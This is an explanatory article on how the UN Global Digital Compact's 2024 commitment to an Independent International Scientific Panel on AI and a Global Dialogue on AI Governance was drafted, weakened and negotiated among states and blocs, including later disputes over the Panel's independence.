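# The Global Digital Compact's 2024 commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI

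## What the Global Digital Compact is and what it promises on AI

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement on digital cooperation among the 193 member states of the United Nations. It covers internet access, online safety, data and artificial intelligence. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. In the Compact's AI section, states promised to create two institutions. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) would assess the evidence on AI's effects, risks and uses, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) would bring governments and others together to discuss how to govern the technology. States left the design of both to a later negotiation.

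### From a single sentence to a chapter

In a 2020 declaration for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded with the report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which introduced the idea of a Global Digital Compact, to be agreed by governments, companies and civil society at a "Summit of the Future". AI came last in his list of possible subjects, after internet access, personal data and misleading content. He gave it one sentence, which said the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" in line with shared global values. He did not propose a scientific panel on AI, but a few pages later he mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example of an expert body that can help keep international cooperation based on evidence.

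Guterres had suggested holding the summit in September 2023, but it took place a year later, and AI moved up the agenda in the meantime. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running history of the process, records that the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators, who run a UN negotiation and write its drafts, in October 2022. Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later. In May 2023 Guterres published a policy brief, United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which covered AI and other emerging technologies as one of its eight topics. Its proposals included a high-level advisory body on AI.

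Governments negotiated the Compact between April and September 2024. In April, IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN talks, noted that the Compact would be added to the Pact only if governments could agree on it. The General Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote, after setting aside a late Russian amendment (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024, resolution 79/1). The UN General Assembly draft of 20 September has one operative sentence, by which the Assembly "adopts the following Pact for the Future and its annexes", so the Compact, as an annex, has the same standing as the Pact. It is not a treaty, and no state had to sign or ratify it.

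### What the resolution binds states to

The Global Digital Compact binds states to very little in law. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* traces this to Article 10 of the UN Charter, which gives the General Assembly the power to discuss and to recommend. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the few exceptions, which are the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. AI governance is not among them. A state that ignores the Compact breaks no legal obligation, and no court can enforce the text against it.

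Agreement without a vote is supposed to make up for some of this. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass that way, according to the same United Nations guide, on the reasoning that a government is more likely to carry out a text it helped to write than one a majority imposed on it. This is plausible, but the guide offers no evidence for it. Consensus shows only that no state disliked the text enough to demand a vote, and a government can join the consensus and still record reservations about particular paragraphs.

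Some Assembly resolutions acquire legal influence over time. *The ‘Quasi-Legislative’ Influence of Landmark General Assembly Resolutions in International Justice* describes a class of resolutions that have helped to identify and develop international law because they record the legal view of the community of states. The Compact's AI paragraphs are unlikely to gain such influence because they contain hardly any rules about what a state or a company may do with AI.

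The documents' weak legal force matters less for their plans to create institutions. Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can create subsidiary bodies by its own decision, and it can give tasks to its President and to the Secretary-General. Setting up a panel therefore depends on one more resolution and some money, while cutting emissions or connecting every school to the internet depends on what happens inside each country. The United Nations' *About the Pact* counts 363 commitments across the Pact and its annexes, 261 of them for member states to carry out, and the promise of a panel was among the easier ones to keep. However, the Assembly cannot oblige a government to share information with such a panel or to act on its findings.

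The same United Nations overview describes the AI promises as the first global agreement of their kind on cooperation in AI governance. That is generous, because the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on capacity-building, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The Compact added a commitment to build standing institutions with membership open to the whole world.

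### The model: scientific assessment

Members of a scientific assessment body collect the published research on a question, weigh it, and report to policymakers what is well established, what is disputed and what has not yet been studied. They do not normally run experiments. The best-known such body is the IPCC, founded in 1988. Scientists write its reports as volunteers, and governments approve the summaries line by line. A full cycle of reports takes five years or more, but governments that have approved a summary find it hard to disown the science in it later. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues stress in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC has a social function as well as its technical one, because it gives people a shared basis of reality to argue from.

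The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI brought this model to AI at the UN. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body had 39 experts from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, who started work in October 2023 and served in a personal capacity. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out that December. The report listed seven functions that some institution or network ought to perform, from the softest to the hardest, but did not propose a particular institution. The softest function was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI".

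For this, they wanted an independent, expert-led process similar to the IPCC but much faster, publishing findings "say every six months". They also wanted arrangements with companies on access to information, and a classification of existing and upcoming AI models by risk. The hardest items on their list were verification and enforcement, which they thought would take about three years to set up.

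In the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the functions had become seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network of centres for capacity development;
- a global fund for AI;
- a global framework for AI training data;
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

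The members proposed that the panel issue an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on areas where AI could serve development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. They named the IPCC and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation as precedents. They did not recommend stronger powers such as monitoring and enforcement, but warned that AI might one day make them necessary.

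The United Nations press release for this report is dated 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. By then governments had been negotiating for months over a text that had included a panel and a dialogue since its first draft in April. If the Advisory Body's written work influenced that draft, the influence came from the interim report.

### Principles and aims: paragraphs 50 to 55

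The AI section, paragraphs 50 to 63, sets out the last of the Compact's five objectives. In it, states recognise the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach"; "risk-based" means stricter treatment for uses of AI that can do more harm. They say that all countries, especially developing ones, should have full and equal representation in AI governance, and that companies, researchers and civil society should take part. They tie this work to international law, including human rights law, and acknowledge efforts already under way elsewhere. They undertake to govern AI in the public interest, with attention to local languages and cultures and to its effects on jobs and the environment. They give the UN an important but not exclusive role, so regional and national regulators keep theirs.

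The emphasis on representation reflects how many countries are absent from AI initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent ones, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every one. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group.

Paragraph 55 contains four aims. States will:

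- (a) assess the "future directions and implications" of AI and improve scientific understanding of it;
- (b) make different countries' approaches to governance more compatible, by sharing best practices and building common understanding;
- (c) help countries, developing ones above all, to build the capacity to use, develop and govern AI;
- (d) promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems.

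The first aim repeats the Advisory Body's first function almost word for word but omits "regularly". In the rest of the section, the Panel serves aim (a), the Dialogue serves aim (b), and several paragraphs on training and funding serve aim (c). Aim (d), which bears most directly on how AI systems behave, has no institution of its own.

### The two promises: paragraph 56

In paragraph 56(a) states commit to establish the Panel, and nearly every word of the sentence settles something or leaves it open.

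States chose to place the Panel "within the United Nations", the one organisation to which they all belong. They could instead have given the task to the OECD, or backed the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which had grown out of the Bletchley summit. The phrase does not specify where in the UN the Panel would sit, so it could be under the General Assembly, inside the Secretariat, or attached to an agency such as UNESCO.

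The words "independent" and "multidisciplinary" describe the Panel's members. "Multidisciplinary" means that they should not all be computer scientists. The Compact does not define "independent". The Advisory Body took it to mean that experts serve in their personal capacity, as its own members did. But scientists at the IPCC can write freely and still need governments to approve their summaries. Paragraph 56 has no rule on whether the Panel would need such approval.

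The phrase "balanced geographic representation" commits states to a Panel with members from all parts of the world. It sets no quota and no limit on how many members may come from one country. It also doesn't specify who chooses the members, which matters because governments would look for different things than scientists would.

The Panel is to promote scientific understanding through "impact, risk and opportunity assessments". This mandate gives AI's benefits the same standing as its dangers, so a report about safety alone would not fulfil it. It does not ask the Panel to make recommendations or propose rules. The plural "assessments" suggests more than one, but the Compact sets no schedule. It includes neither the six-month interval in the interim report nor the annual one in the final report.

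The Panel is also to draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks. This means it will synthesize existing work, as the IPCC does, and it reassures the sponsors of other efforts, including the UK's report, that the UN does not mean to replace them. Paragraph 56 leaves out the Advisory Body's idea of arrangements with companies on access to information. The gap matters more than it would in climate science, where most of the evidence is public. Much of what is known about the most advanced AI systems is held by the companies that build them, and the paragraph gives the Panel no right to see it.

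The second promise, in paragraph 56(b), is to initiate the Dialogue within the United Nations, involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders." It will take place "in the margins of existing relevant" UN conferences and meetings, so states commit to no new summit. This saves money and spares small delegations another trip, but it also tends to keep the meeting short. The Advisory Body had suggested the same arrangement, but with two meetings a year and a clear agenda: sharing best practices, reporting serious AI incidents voluntarily, and discussing the panel's reports, much as climate negotiators discuss the IPCC's. Paragraph 56 includes neither the schedule nor the agenda, and it doesn't require participants in either the Panel or the Dialogue to read the other's work.

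### The hand-over and the remaining paragraphs

States left most of these gaps to be settled later. In paragraph 57 they ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, during the Assembly's seventy-ninth session, which ran until September 2025. The co-facilitators are to work out the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue through an intergovernmental process. Governments make the decisions in this process, but the co-facilitators also consult other stakeholders. The Assembly then adopts the result. The Compact sets no deadline for finishing this work. The Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, according to the Panel's UN website.

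States also call on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Standards are the technical specifications engineers use to build and test products. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards published by the main organisations by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but found no agreed definitions of common terms such as "fairness" or "safety". It proposed a standing exchange with a register of definitions. States instead only asked the organisations, which the Assembly does not control, to cooperate.

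On capacity-building, states say they will use existing UN and other mechanisms to widen access to AI applications and to build skills in high-performance computing in developing countries. They also encourage partnerships for training, open models and data, and affordable computing power. The Advisory Body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

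The last point, in paragraph 63, is funding. States ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the Advisory Body's recommendation of a global fund. The day before adoption, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, told a UN audience that the Compact "encourages the establishment of a global fund on AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). The adopted paragraph is more cautious, as the Secretary-General is asked only to prepare options and no government has to pay into any of them.

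## How the AI clauses changed between April and September 2024

The Swedish and Zambian co-facilitators wrote six versions of the Compact before the Assembly adopted it. All six include the Panel and some form of the Dialogue. The April draft also had a publishing schedule for the Panel and a budget for an AI fund. The schedule and the fund were gone by mid-July.

| Version (2024) | Panel's subject | Panel's reports and tasks | Dialogue | UN's role | Money for AI |
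|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | AI | Reports every six months; early warning; common definitions and assessment methods | Yearly meeting of experts, including government AI safety institutes | "Central" | Global fund with a $100 million target |
| Rev.1, 15 May | AI and emerging technologies | Reports at no stated interval; common definitions, assessment methods and mitigation measures | Yearly "Contact Group" of government experts | "Vital" | Global fund starting at $100 million |
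| Rev.2, 26 June | AI | Annual reports; finding gaps in knowledge | Yearly meeting of member states, drawing on the Panel's reports | "Critical" | Global fund, no amount |
| Rev.3, 11 July | AI | Assessments; no mention of reports | Governments and all stakeholders, no set frequency; may draw on the Panel's work | "Important" | Financing options |
| Rev.4, 27 August; version of 6 September; adopted text, 22 September | AI | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3, but with no link to the Panel | "Important" | Voluntary financing options, with a mention of a proposed global fund |

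The last row gives the adopted wording, which the three final versions probably share.

### The Panel's tasks

The zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, proposed that the Panel report every six months, the interval the Advisory Body had suggested in its interim report. The Panel would draw on "horizon-scanning" (monitoring for new developments) by national and regional bodies and give early warning when necessary. It would also support academic partnerships and help develop common definitions, classifications and assessment methods for AI.

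Early warning appears only in this version. It would have given the Panel grounds to speak up between reports, which matters a lot in a field where companies release new models every few months. The co-facilitators removed it six weeks later in Rev.1, along with the six-month interval and the academic partnerships. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists the main changes but mentions none of these deletions. It does record that the Panel would now cover emerging technologies as well as AI. The AI section of Rev.1, in the copy kept by Digital Watch, does not list those other technologies, so the Panel would have had to decide the limits of its own subject. Rev.1 also gave the Panel a part in developing "mitigation measures", meaning ways to reduce risks, which was the closest any draft came to asking the scientists what governments should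 do.

In Rev.2 the co-facilitators went back to AI alone and set an interval of one year. They also deleted the work on mitigation, definitions and assessment methods, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes. This was a loss, because nobody can compare the results when two institutes test the same model for the same danger with different methods, and an international panel was an obvious place to agree on common methods. The co-facilitators gave the Panel the milder task of identifying "knowledge gaps" and emerging opportunities and challenges.

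The next version, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dropped that task and the annual reports. The Panel would still carry out assessments, but the text did not require it to publish them. It would presumably publish something, but there was no schedule to hold it to. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, compared Rev.2 and Rev.3 almost phrase by phrase but did not mention the annual reports, the most concrete thing the Panel lost in July.

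### Independence and geographic balance

Some of the changes strengthened the clause. The zero draft and Rev.1 had no rule on where the Panel's members should come from. In Rev.2, the co-facilitators added "balanced geographic representation" and called for the full and equal representation of all countries in AI governance, "especially developing countries". Rev.1 had referred only to equal participation.

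At first, the text used "independent" to describe the Panel's assessments. Rev.3 used it to describe the Panel itself, and the adopted text made it part of the Panel's name. Calling the Panel itself independent is a stronger commitment, because a body that governments control can still commission an independent assessment.

The assessments also ended up covering more. The zero draft covered risks and opportunities, Rev.2 covered impacts and risks, and Rev.3 covered all three. Surasky writes that every change he marks in the Rev.3 clauses "removes precision or scope". He is right about precision, but the additions of opportunities and of an independent panel are evidence against his claim about scope. By July the co-facilitators had added detail about what sort of body the Panel would be while reducing the detail about what it would have to produce.

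Rev.3 replaced the phrase "under the auspices of the UN" with "within the United Nations". The earlier wording might have allowed a panel based elsewhere to operate under the UN's name. The change ties the Panel more firmly to the UN, which could help its legitimacy but might also expose it to more pressure from member states.

### From a meeting of experts to an open meeting

The Dialogue changed more than the Panel. In the zero draft, it was a yearly meeting of experts from civil society, universities, companies and the engineering community. Governments would take part through their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) or equivalent offices. The participants would work on compatible frameworks for safety and risk management, and promote standards from the AI safety summits.

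Rev.1 changed this to an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", made up of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance. It would meet once a year alongside a major UN conference. Companies, academics and civil society could support its work from outside, for example at the AI for Good Summit run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

Digital Watch describes Rev.2 as "reverting" to the idea of a global dialogue. The name did return, but the participants were now member states, who did not have to send experts, and everyone else could only offer "inputs". The co-facilitators also dropped safety from the Dialogue's purpose, leaving shared understandings and best practices on AI governance.

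Rev.3 reopened the Dialogue to participants other than governments, saying it would involve "governments and all relevant stakeholders". This made Rev.3 closer to the zero draft on attendance than either of the two versions in between. But it dropped the Dialogue's yearly schedule and stated purpose, so companies and civil society gained access to a meeting that might be rare and had no agenda.

The drafts linked the Panel and the Dialogue for about two months. Neither the zero draft nor Rev.1 connected them. In Rev.2 the Dialogue "would be informed by the reports" of the Panel, and in Rev.3 it "could be informed by the work" of the Panel. The adopted text has neither phrase. Removing the Rev.3 wording changed little in practice, because it put no duty on anyone. The earlier change from "would" to "could" mattered more, because Rev.2 had guaranteed that governments would hear from the scientists.

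A similar cut to the aims that precede the two promises removed the idea that governments would work together on the content of safety rules. In Rev.1 and Rev.2, states would support compatible approaches to AI governance and "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". From Rev.3 onwards, they would support compatible approaches by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Elsewhere, the section still referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on standards organisations to uphold safety.

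### The UN's role and the status of science

The first four drafts described the UN's role in AI governance as "central", "vital", "critical" and "important", in that order. The first and last changes mattered most. A central role implies that other efforts should be organised around the UN, while a vital or critical role implies only that governance would suffer without it. "Important" is weaker than either. The verbs, however, became stronger. In the zero draft the UN would only support international AI governance, while in Rev.3 it would have a part in "shaping, enabling and supporting" it.

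The aim of promoting "scientific consensus" in Rev.1 became promoting "scientific understanding" in the United Nations copy of Rev.2. This is a lower target, because consensus means that experts converge on a finding, while a report can improve understanding by explaining why they disagree. The new wording may suit AI better, since researchers differ sharply about its future risks and a panel required to promote consensus might be tempted to leave out minority views. In Rev.3 the co-facilitators also added "scientific understanding" to the Panel's own mandate.

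Successive drafts also weakened states' commitment to UNESCO's existing recommendation on AI ethics. In the zero draft, states would "commit to adhere" to it. Rev.1 listed it as an example of a voluntary instrument that states would respect, and in Rev.2 they would only take it into account. But Rev.2 also added the aim of transparency, accountability and human oversight, and encouraged open AI models and training data for developing countries. Rev.3 moved the words "in the non-military domain" from the AI section to the Compact's introduction, where they limit the whole agreement.

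### The AI fund

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. Governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute voluntarily. The fund would pay for good data sets, computing capacity to run existing models on local data, and training. The target was modest, at less than $1 million for each of the more than 130 countries in the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

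Rev.1 kept the plan for a fund and called the $100 million an "initial amount". Rev.2 dropped the figure and limited the fund to AI, but still required the Secretary-General to establish it, consult possible contributors and report on progress within 12 months. Rev.3 dropped the fund. States would instead invite him to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider. Surasky calls this a "timid invitation", and the comparison with Rev.2 supports that description, since the Secretary-General was no longer required to set up a fund.

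The adopted text reversed a little of this weakening by mentioning a global fund again. It also added the word "voluntary", but this removed no obligation, because no draft had ever required governments to pay.

### The silence procedure in July

According to Surasky, the talks were well behind their original timetable when the co-facilitators held the last consultation meeting on Rev.3, scheduled for 3 July. On Friday 12 July they sent Rev.3 to governments under a silence procedure, with a deadline of 3 p.m. the following Tuesday.

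*Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by the internet research group DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), explains the silence procedure. The co-facilitators circulate a text and set a deadline. If no government objects by then, the text counts as agreed. A government or bloc that disagrees "breaks silence" on particular passages, and only those passages reopen for negotiation. The procedure saves time but puts the burden on those who object. In this case, a delegation had a weekend and about two working days to read a long document, get instructions from its capital and decide which passages to contest.

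Many states did object. Surasky names the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, among others. If his list is right, the objectors spoke for most of the UN's members, because the EU and the G77 alone account for more than 150 states. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) puts the number at more than ten states in the period before the summit, without naming them. It is clear that there were objections, since Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, reported "multiple objections" the next day. The names come from Surasky, who gives no source for them and makes at least one mistake about the draft. He says the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, was removed from a paragraph of Rev.3 that mentions it by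 name.

Surasky also reports that the reopened parts included paragraphs 49 to 56, which covered almost everything of substance on AI: the UN's role, the four aims, the Panel, the Dialogue, and the procedure for designing both. The other two reopened areas were internet governance and the follow-up to the Compact. Markovski's message lists objections only in those two areas, but he was following internet policy and did not offer a complete list.

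The drafts partly support Surasky. Paragraph 55 of Rev.3 contained a phrase linking the Dialogue to the Panel that is missing from the adopted text, so that paragraph was reworked. However, the financing clause in paragraph 62, outside the range he gives, also changed. Either his list is incomplete or states returned to a passage that the procedure had closed.

With the Panel's paragraph open again, governments had a chance to restore the annual reports. They did not take it.

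### Complaints about the closed talks

After 16 July only member states took part in the negotiations, as Markovski had told the mailing list would happen. The co-facilitators had published the first three drafts but did not initially publish Rev.3, which people outside the talks read in a leaked copy. The United Nations later added it to its public page of drafts.

On 19 July more than thirty organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, protested in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They pointed out that the Compact invites civil society to endorse it and help carry it out, and asked how anyone could endorse a text "negotiated only among States". They objected that outsiders would have no meaningful part in designing the new bodies, citing the paragraphs on the Panel and the Dialogue. They wanted a study of what existing institutions lacked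 before governments created more. They feared that moving digital policy to UN headquarters in New York would shut out groups that had taken part for twenty years in more accessible forums.

The organisations are partly right about the new bodies. Rev.3 did provide for "consultations with other relevant stakeholders" on the terms of reference, but within an "intergovernmental process", a phrase that no earlier draft had applied to the Panel. Under Rev.2, the future co-facilitators would have consulted both states and stakeholders, although the Assembly would still have made the final decision. The organisations also complained, correctly, that the AI section no longer mentioned gender equality, but Rev.2 had already dropped the reference.

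Governments normally negotiate Assembly resolutions among themselves, since they make the commitments. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because a silence procedure does not require an unpublished draft, and people who had contributed to the process for two years could not tell which passages were in dispute.

On 22 August the office of the UN's technology envoy held an open consultation, the first since May. According to DNSRF, participants read out two-minute statements without any real debate. The next draft appeared five days later, which left little time to use their comments.

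### Rev.4 and the version of 6 September

The co-facilitators issued Rev.4 on 27 August, again under a silence procedure, with a deadline two days later. Alexander (2024), an internet policy specialist, posted an unofficial copy to the mailing list Markovski had used. She wrote in her summary that "the new AI panel and annual dialogue remain". The word "annual" is probably a holdover from earlier drafts, because it appears in neither Rev.3 nor the adopted text.

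Objections broke this silence procedure too. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, reports in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that Russia and some members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, objected before the deadline. They objected mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. He does not mention AI among the disputed subjects.

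The co-facilitators then made two changes and passed the text to the President of the General Assembly. According to replies to Alexander's *Latest on GDC* (2024), the changes weakened the language on internet shutdowns and replaced "abuse" with "exploitation" in another paragraph. Justin Fair, a US State Department official, confirmed on the list that only two paragraphs had changed since Rev.4, and said most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact while still arguing over the Pact. The AI wording that the Assembly adopted on 22 September was therefore very likely in place by 27 August.

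## What the main states and blocs wanted

The drafts alone do not show which governments asked for which changes, but governments' public statements reveal some of them. On 5 April 2024, four days after the zero draft came out, the co-facilitators presented it at UN headquarters, and most of the main players gave their first reactions. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) has an automatic transcript of the meeting, which garbles some words but leaves the positions clear. Russia did not speak, so the evidence for its views comes from later statements and votes.

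### The UN's role in AI governance

Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for "a leading role for the UN in AI governance". China went further in its own statement, calling for the UN to be "the main channel". Their best argument is that most developing countries belong to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, so they have no say if the OECD or the G7 writes the rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made this case in July, when he called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to the Oneindia press report *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

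The United States and the EU replied that other bodies were already doing much of the work. The US named several UN agencies, including ITU and UNESCO, and wanted "rigorous analysis" behind any recommendation for UN governance of AI. The EU also mentioned a body outside the UN, the Global Partnership on AI, which has a few dozen member countries. It said other forums might be technically better equipped to develop standards or build capacity. The point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't help countries that have no seat in those forums.

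The two sides were closer on new institutions than these statements suggest. The G77 also said that states should consider new bodies only where they filled gaps, because the UN was short of money. The EU looked forward to discussing the Panel in more detail. Brazil had endorsed an international scientific body in February, before there was a zero draft, according to a machine-written summary in Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024).

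The UK was more hesitant. It wanted more discussion before the UN set up permanent structures such as the Panel, and doubted that common definitions were a good use of the UN's effort. The co-facilitators removed definitions from the Panel's mandate in June. Costa Rica welcomed both the Panel and the Dialogue but asked where governments would make the decisions that the two were supposed to inform. The adopted Compact does not create a forum for those decisions.

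In private the US took a harder line. Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, a report for the news site Devex, quotes a confidential paper in which the US told other governments that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnership, and/or mechanisms are premature". If the quotation is accurate, the US did not want the Compact to create either the Panel or the AI fund. The final Compact did not create the fund. Lynch also lists the US, China and Russia among the governments that rejected the July draft, and a diplomatic source told him that the Panel and the Dialogue were still heavily disputed.

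The EU got some of the wording it wanted. In April it asked for a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based approach" to AI governance, and the adopted text has a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach".

### Two resolutions, two priorities

In 2024 the US and China each led negotiations on a General Assembly resolution on AI. The American one, Resolution 78/265, was adopted in March with more than 120 sponsors. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps countries meet the UN's development goals. The Chinese one, Resolution 78/311, was adopted in July with more than 140 sponsors and urged governments to close the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said China had proposed it because the gap was widening.

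Both the US and Chinese resolutions passed by consensus, and each government supported the other's text, so the rivalry was mostly about which problem should come first. Negotiations over the Chinese text were more contentious. According to Lynch, the US had misgivings and supported it only after China emphasised human rights, deleted passages denouncing unilateral sanctions, and amended a clause calling for the UN to play a central role in AI governance.

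The passage on sanctions mattered to China. Oneindia reports that Fu also attacked US plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, and both China and the G77 had complained in April about "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that one country imposes on its own. The word "central" had also disappeared from the Compact's drafts. US objections may explain both this change and the one in the Chinese resolution, but Lynch documents only the one in the resolution.

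### Technology and money for developing countries

The G77 judged the Compact mainly by what it offered on capacity-building. In April it said it was unacceptable that the zero draft promised technology transfer only on "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" terms. Under such terms, the owner of a technology can refuse to share it or set the price. The US wanted safeguards for intellectual property, which it said would promote innovation. The American view largely prevailed, since the adopted AI section encourages partnerships but does not require anyone to share technology.

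China supported the bloc's demands. At a consultation on 29 February, it had asked for technology transfer, digital infrastructure, finance and training for developing countries, according to Digital Watch's machine-written summary. The African Group also wanted changes to the global financial system, arguing that a country deep in economic trouble will not close a digital gap with digital projects alone.

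Richer countries were wary of the proposed AI fund. The EU asked what the new structures would cost and what they would add. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number of new bodies and funds and the contributions they would need, and the UK asked for "compelling evidence" that they were necessary. None of the rich countries that spoke on 5 April endorsed the AI fund, although Costa Rica did. Lynch reports that the Advisory Body first considered a start-up fund of $1 billion, then cut it to $100 million. The smaller fund still had too little support among likely donors.

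### Russia's amendment on the day of adoption

Russia objected more to the Pact as a whole than to its AI provisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024) says the summit on 22 September 2024 followed "a series of broken silence procedures". Guterres had prepared three speeches, one each for approval, rejection and an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

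Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment to the Pact. Congo Basin Forest Partnership (2024) lists Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The amendment would have added a rule against intervention in matters of national sovereignty and given priority to deliberation among governments. The UN's news service, in a story also published as Global Issues' *Pact for the Future*, described this as in effect downplaying the role of civil society and the private sector. A general rule of that kind would have been hard to reconcile with the promise of a Dialogue open to "all relevant stakeholders".

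According to DW, Vershinin complained that dissatisfied countries had not had the chance to negotiate further. His complaint was fair, at least about the Compact's two silence procedures, which were hurried.

The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African Group, replied that the world's problems required more solidarity, and moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. States vote on such a motion to decide whether to consider a proposal, not whether to adopt it. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported 143 votes in favour of the motion and 15 abstentions, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran against.

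The 143 states voted to keep the deal, though many of them may have agreed with Russia on sovereignty. In April, the G77 had asked for respect for national sovereignty and for governments to lead on public policy for the internet. But its African members had a Pact they wanted and would not reopen it on the last day.

Russia then distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. According to TASS, Vershinin was particularly concerned about disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office's work. Neither issue has much to do with AI, and Russia did not stay away from the Panel for long.

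### Should governments steer the Panel?

The Compact promised an "independent" panel but did not specify whom it should be independent from. In early 2025 the new co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, had to settle this, and it became one of the hardest points in the talks.

Iraq set out the bloc's official position on 14 March 2025, in a statement published by the Group of 77 (2025). The bloc wanted a structure with several tiers:

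- a plenary of government representatives at the top;
- a bureau, or leadership group, whose members states would nominate and elect;
- working groups of independent scientists, chosen on merit through an open process.

The bloc wanted fair geographical representation in every tier. It "strongly" rejected a separate selection committee, since states would elect the bureau. It wanted the Panel to publish annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports, close to what the Advisory Body had proposed and more than the Compact had promised. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent.

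The bloc argued that the Panel needed "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility. The obvious example in support of this view is the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the developing countries, recalls that the Global North (the richer countries) "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". His article also contains a good argument for their position. IPCC reports take years, and getting them approved has become harder as climate change has become more political. A panel that has to report on AI every year could not work that way, and a government with a large AI industry would have a strong reason to delay an unwelcome finding.

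Oweke remembers his own side asking only for more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments would give administrative and governance guidance. This is much milder than the March statement, which called for a plenary of governments and an elected bureau. Either the bloc retreated during the talks or he remembers its position as softer than it was. His account of the Global North is also one negotiator's recollection, from the opposing side, but it fits what the EU and the UK later said in public about independence.

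He reports wide agreement on two other threats to independence. Governments wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, which fund much of the research it would assess. Four of the 40 members eventually appointed still have their main jobs at large US technology firms. Governments also wanted to limit UN staff to administrative help, partly because UN agencies compete for AI mandates and donors' money.

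In May 2025, in the first revision of their draft, the co-facilitators proposed a compromise on appointments, with an Independent Appointment Committee to help oversee the choice of members. The second revision replaced it with a process that gave states more control. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, called this "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025) and asked for a broader role for outsiders.

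Dropping the committee met one of the G77's demands from March, but the bloc still said it could not support the June draft. According to Global Partners Digital, the bloc wanted institutions that prioritized helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The dispute was therefore about more than control of the Panel, because many members saw little gain in even a well-designed scientific body if it came without practical help.

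Neither side got the method it preferred for selecting members. The Secretary-General recommended the members and the General Assembly appointed them, so governments could vote on the list but did not draw it up.

### Who should take part in the Dialogue?

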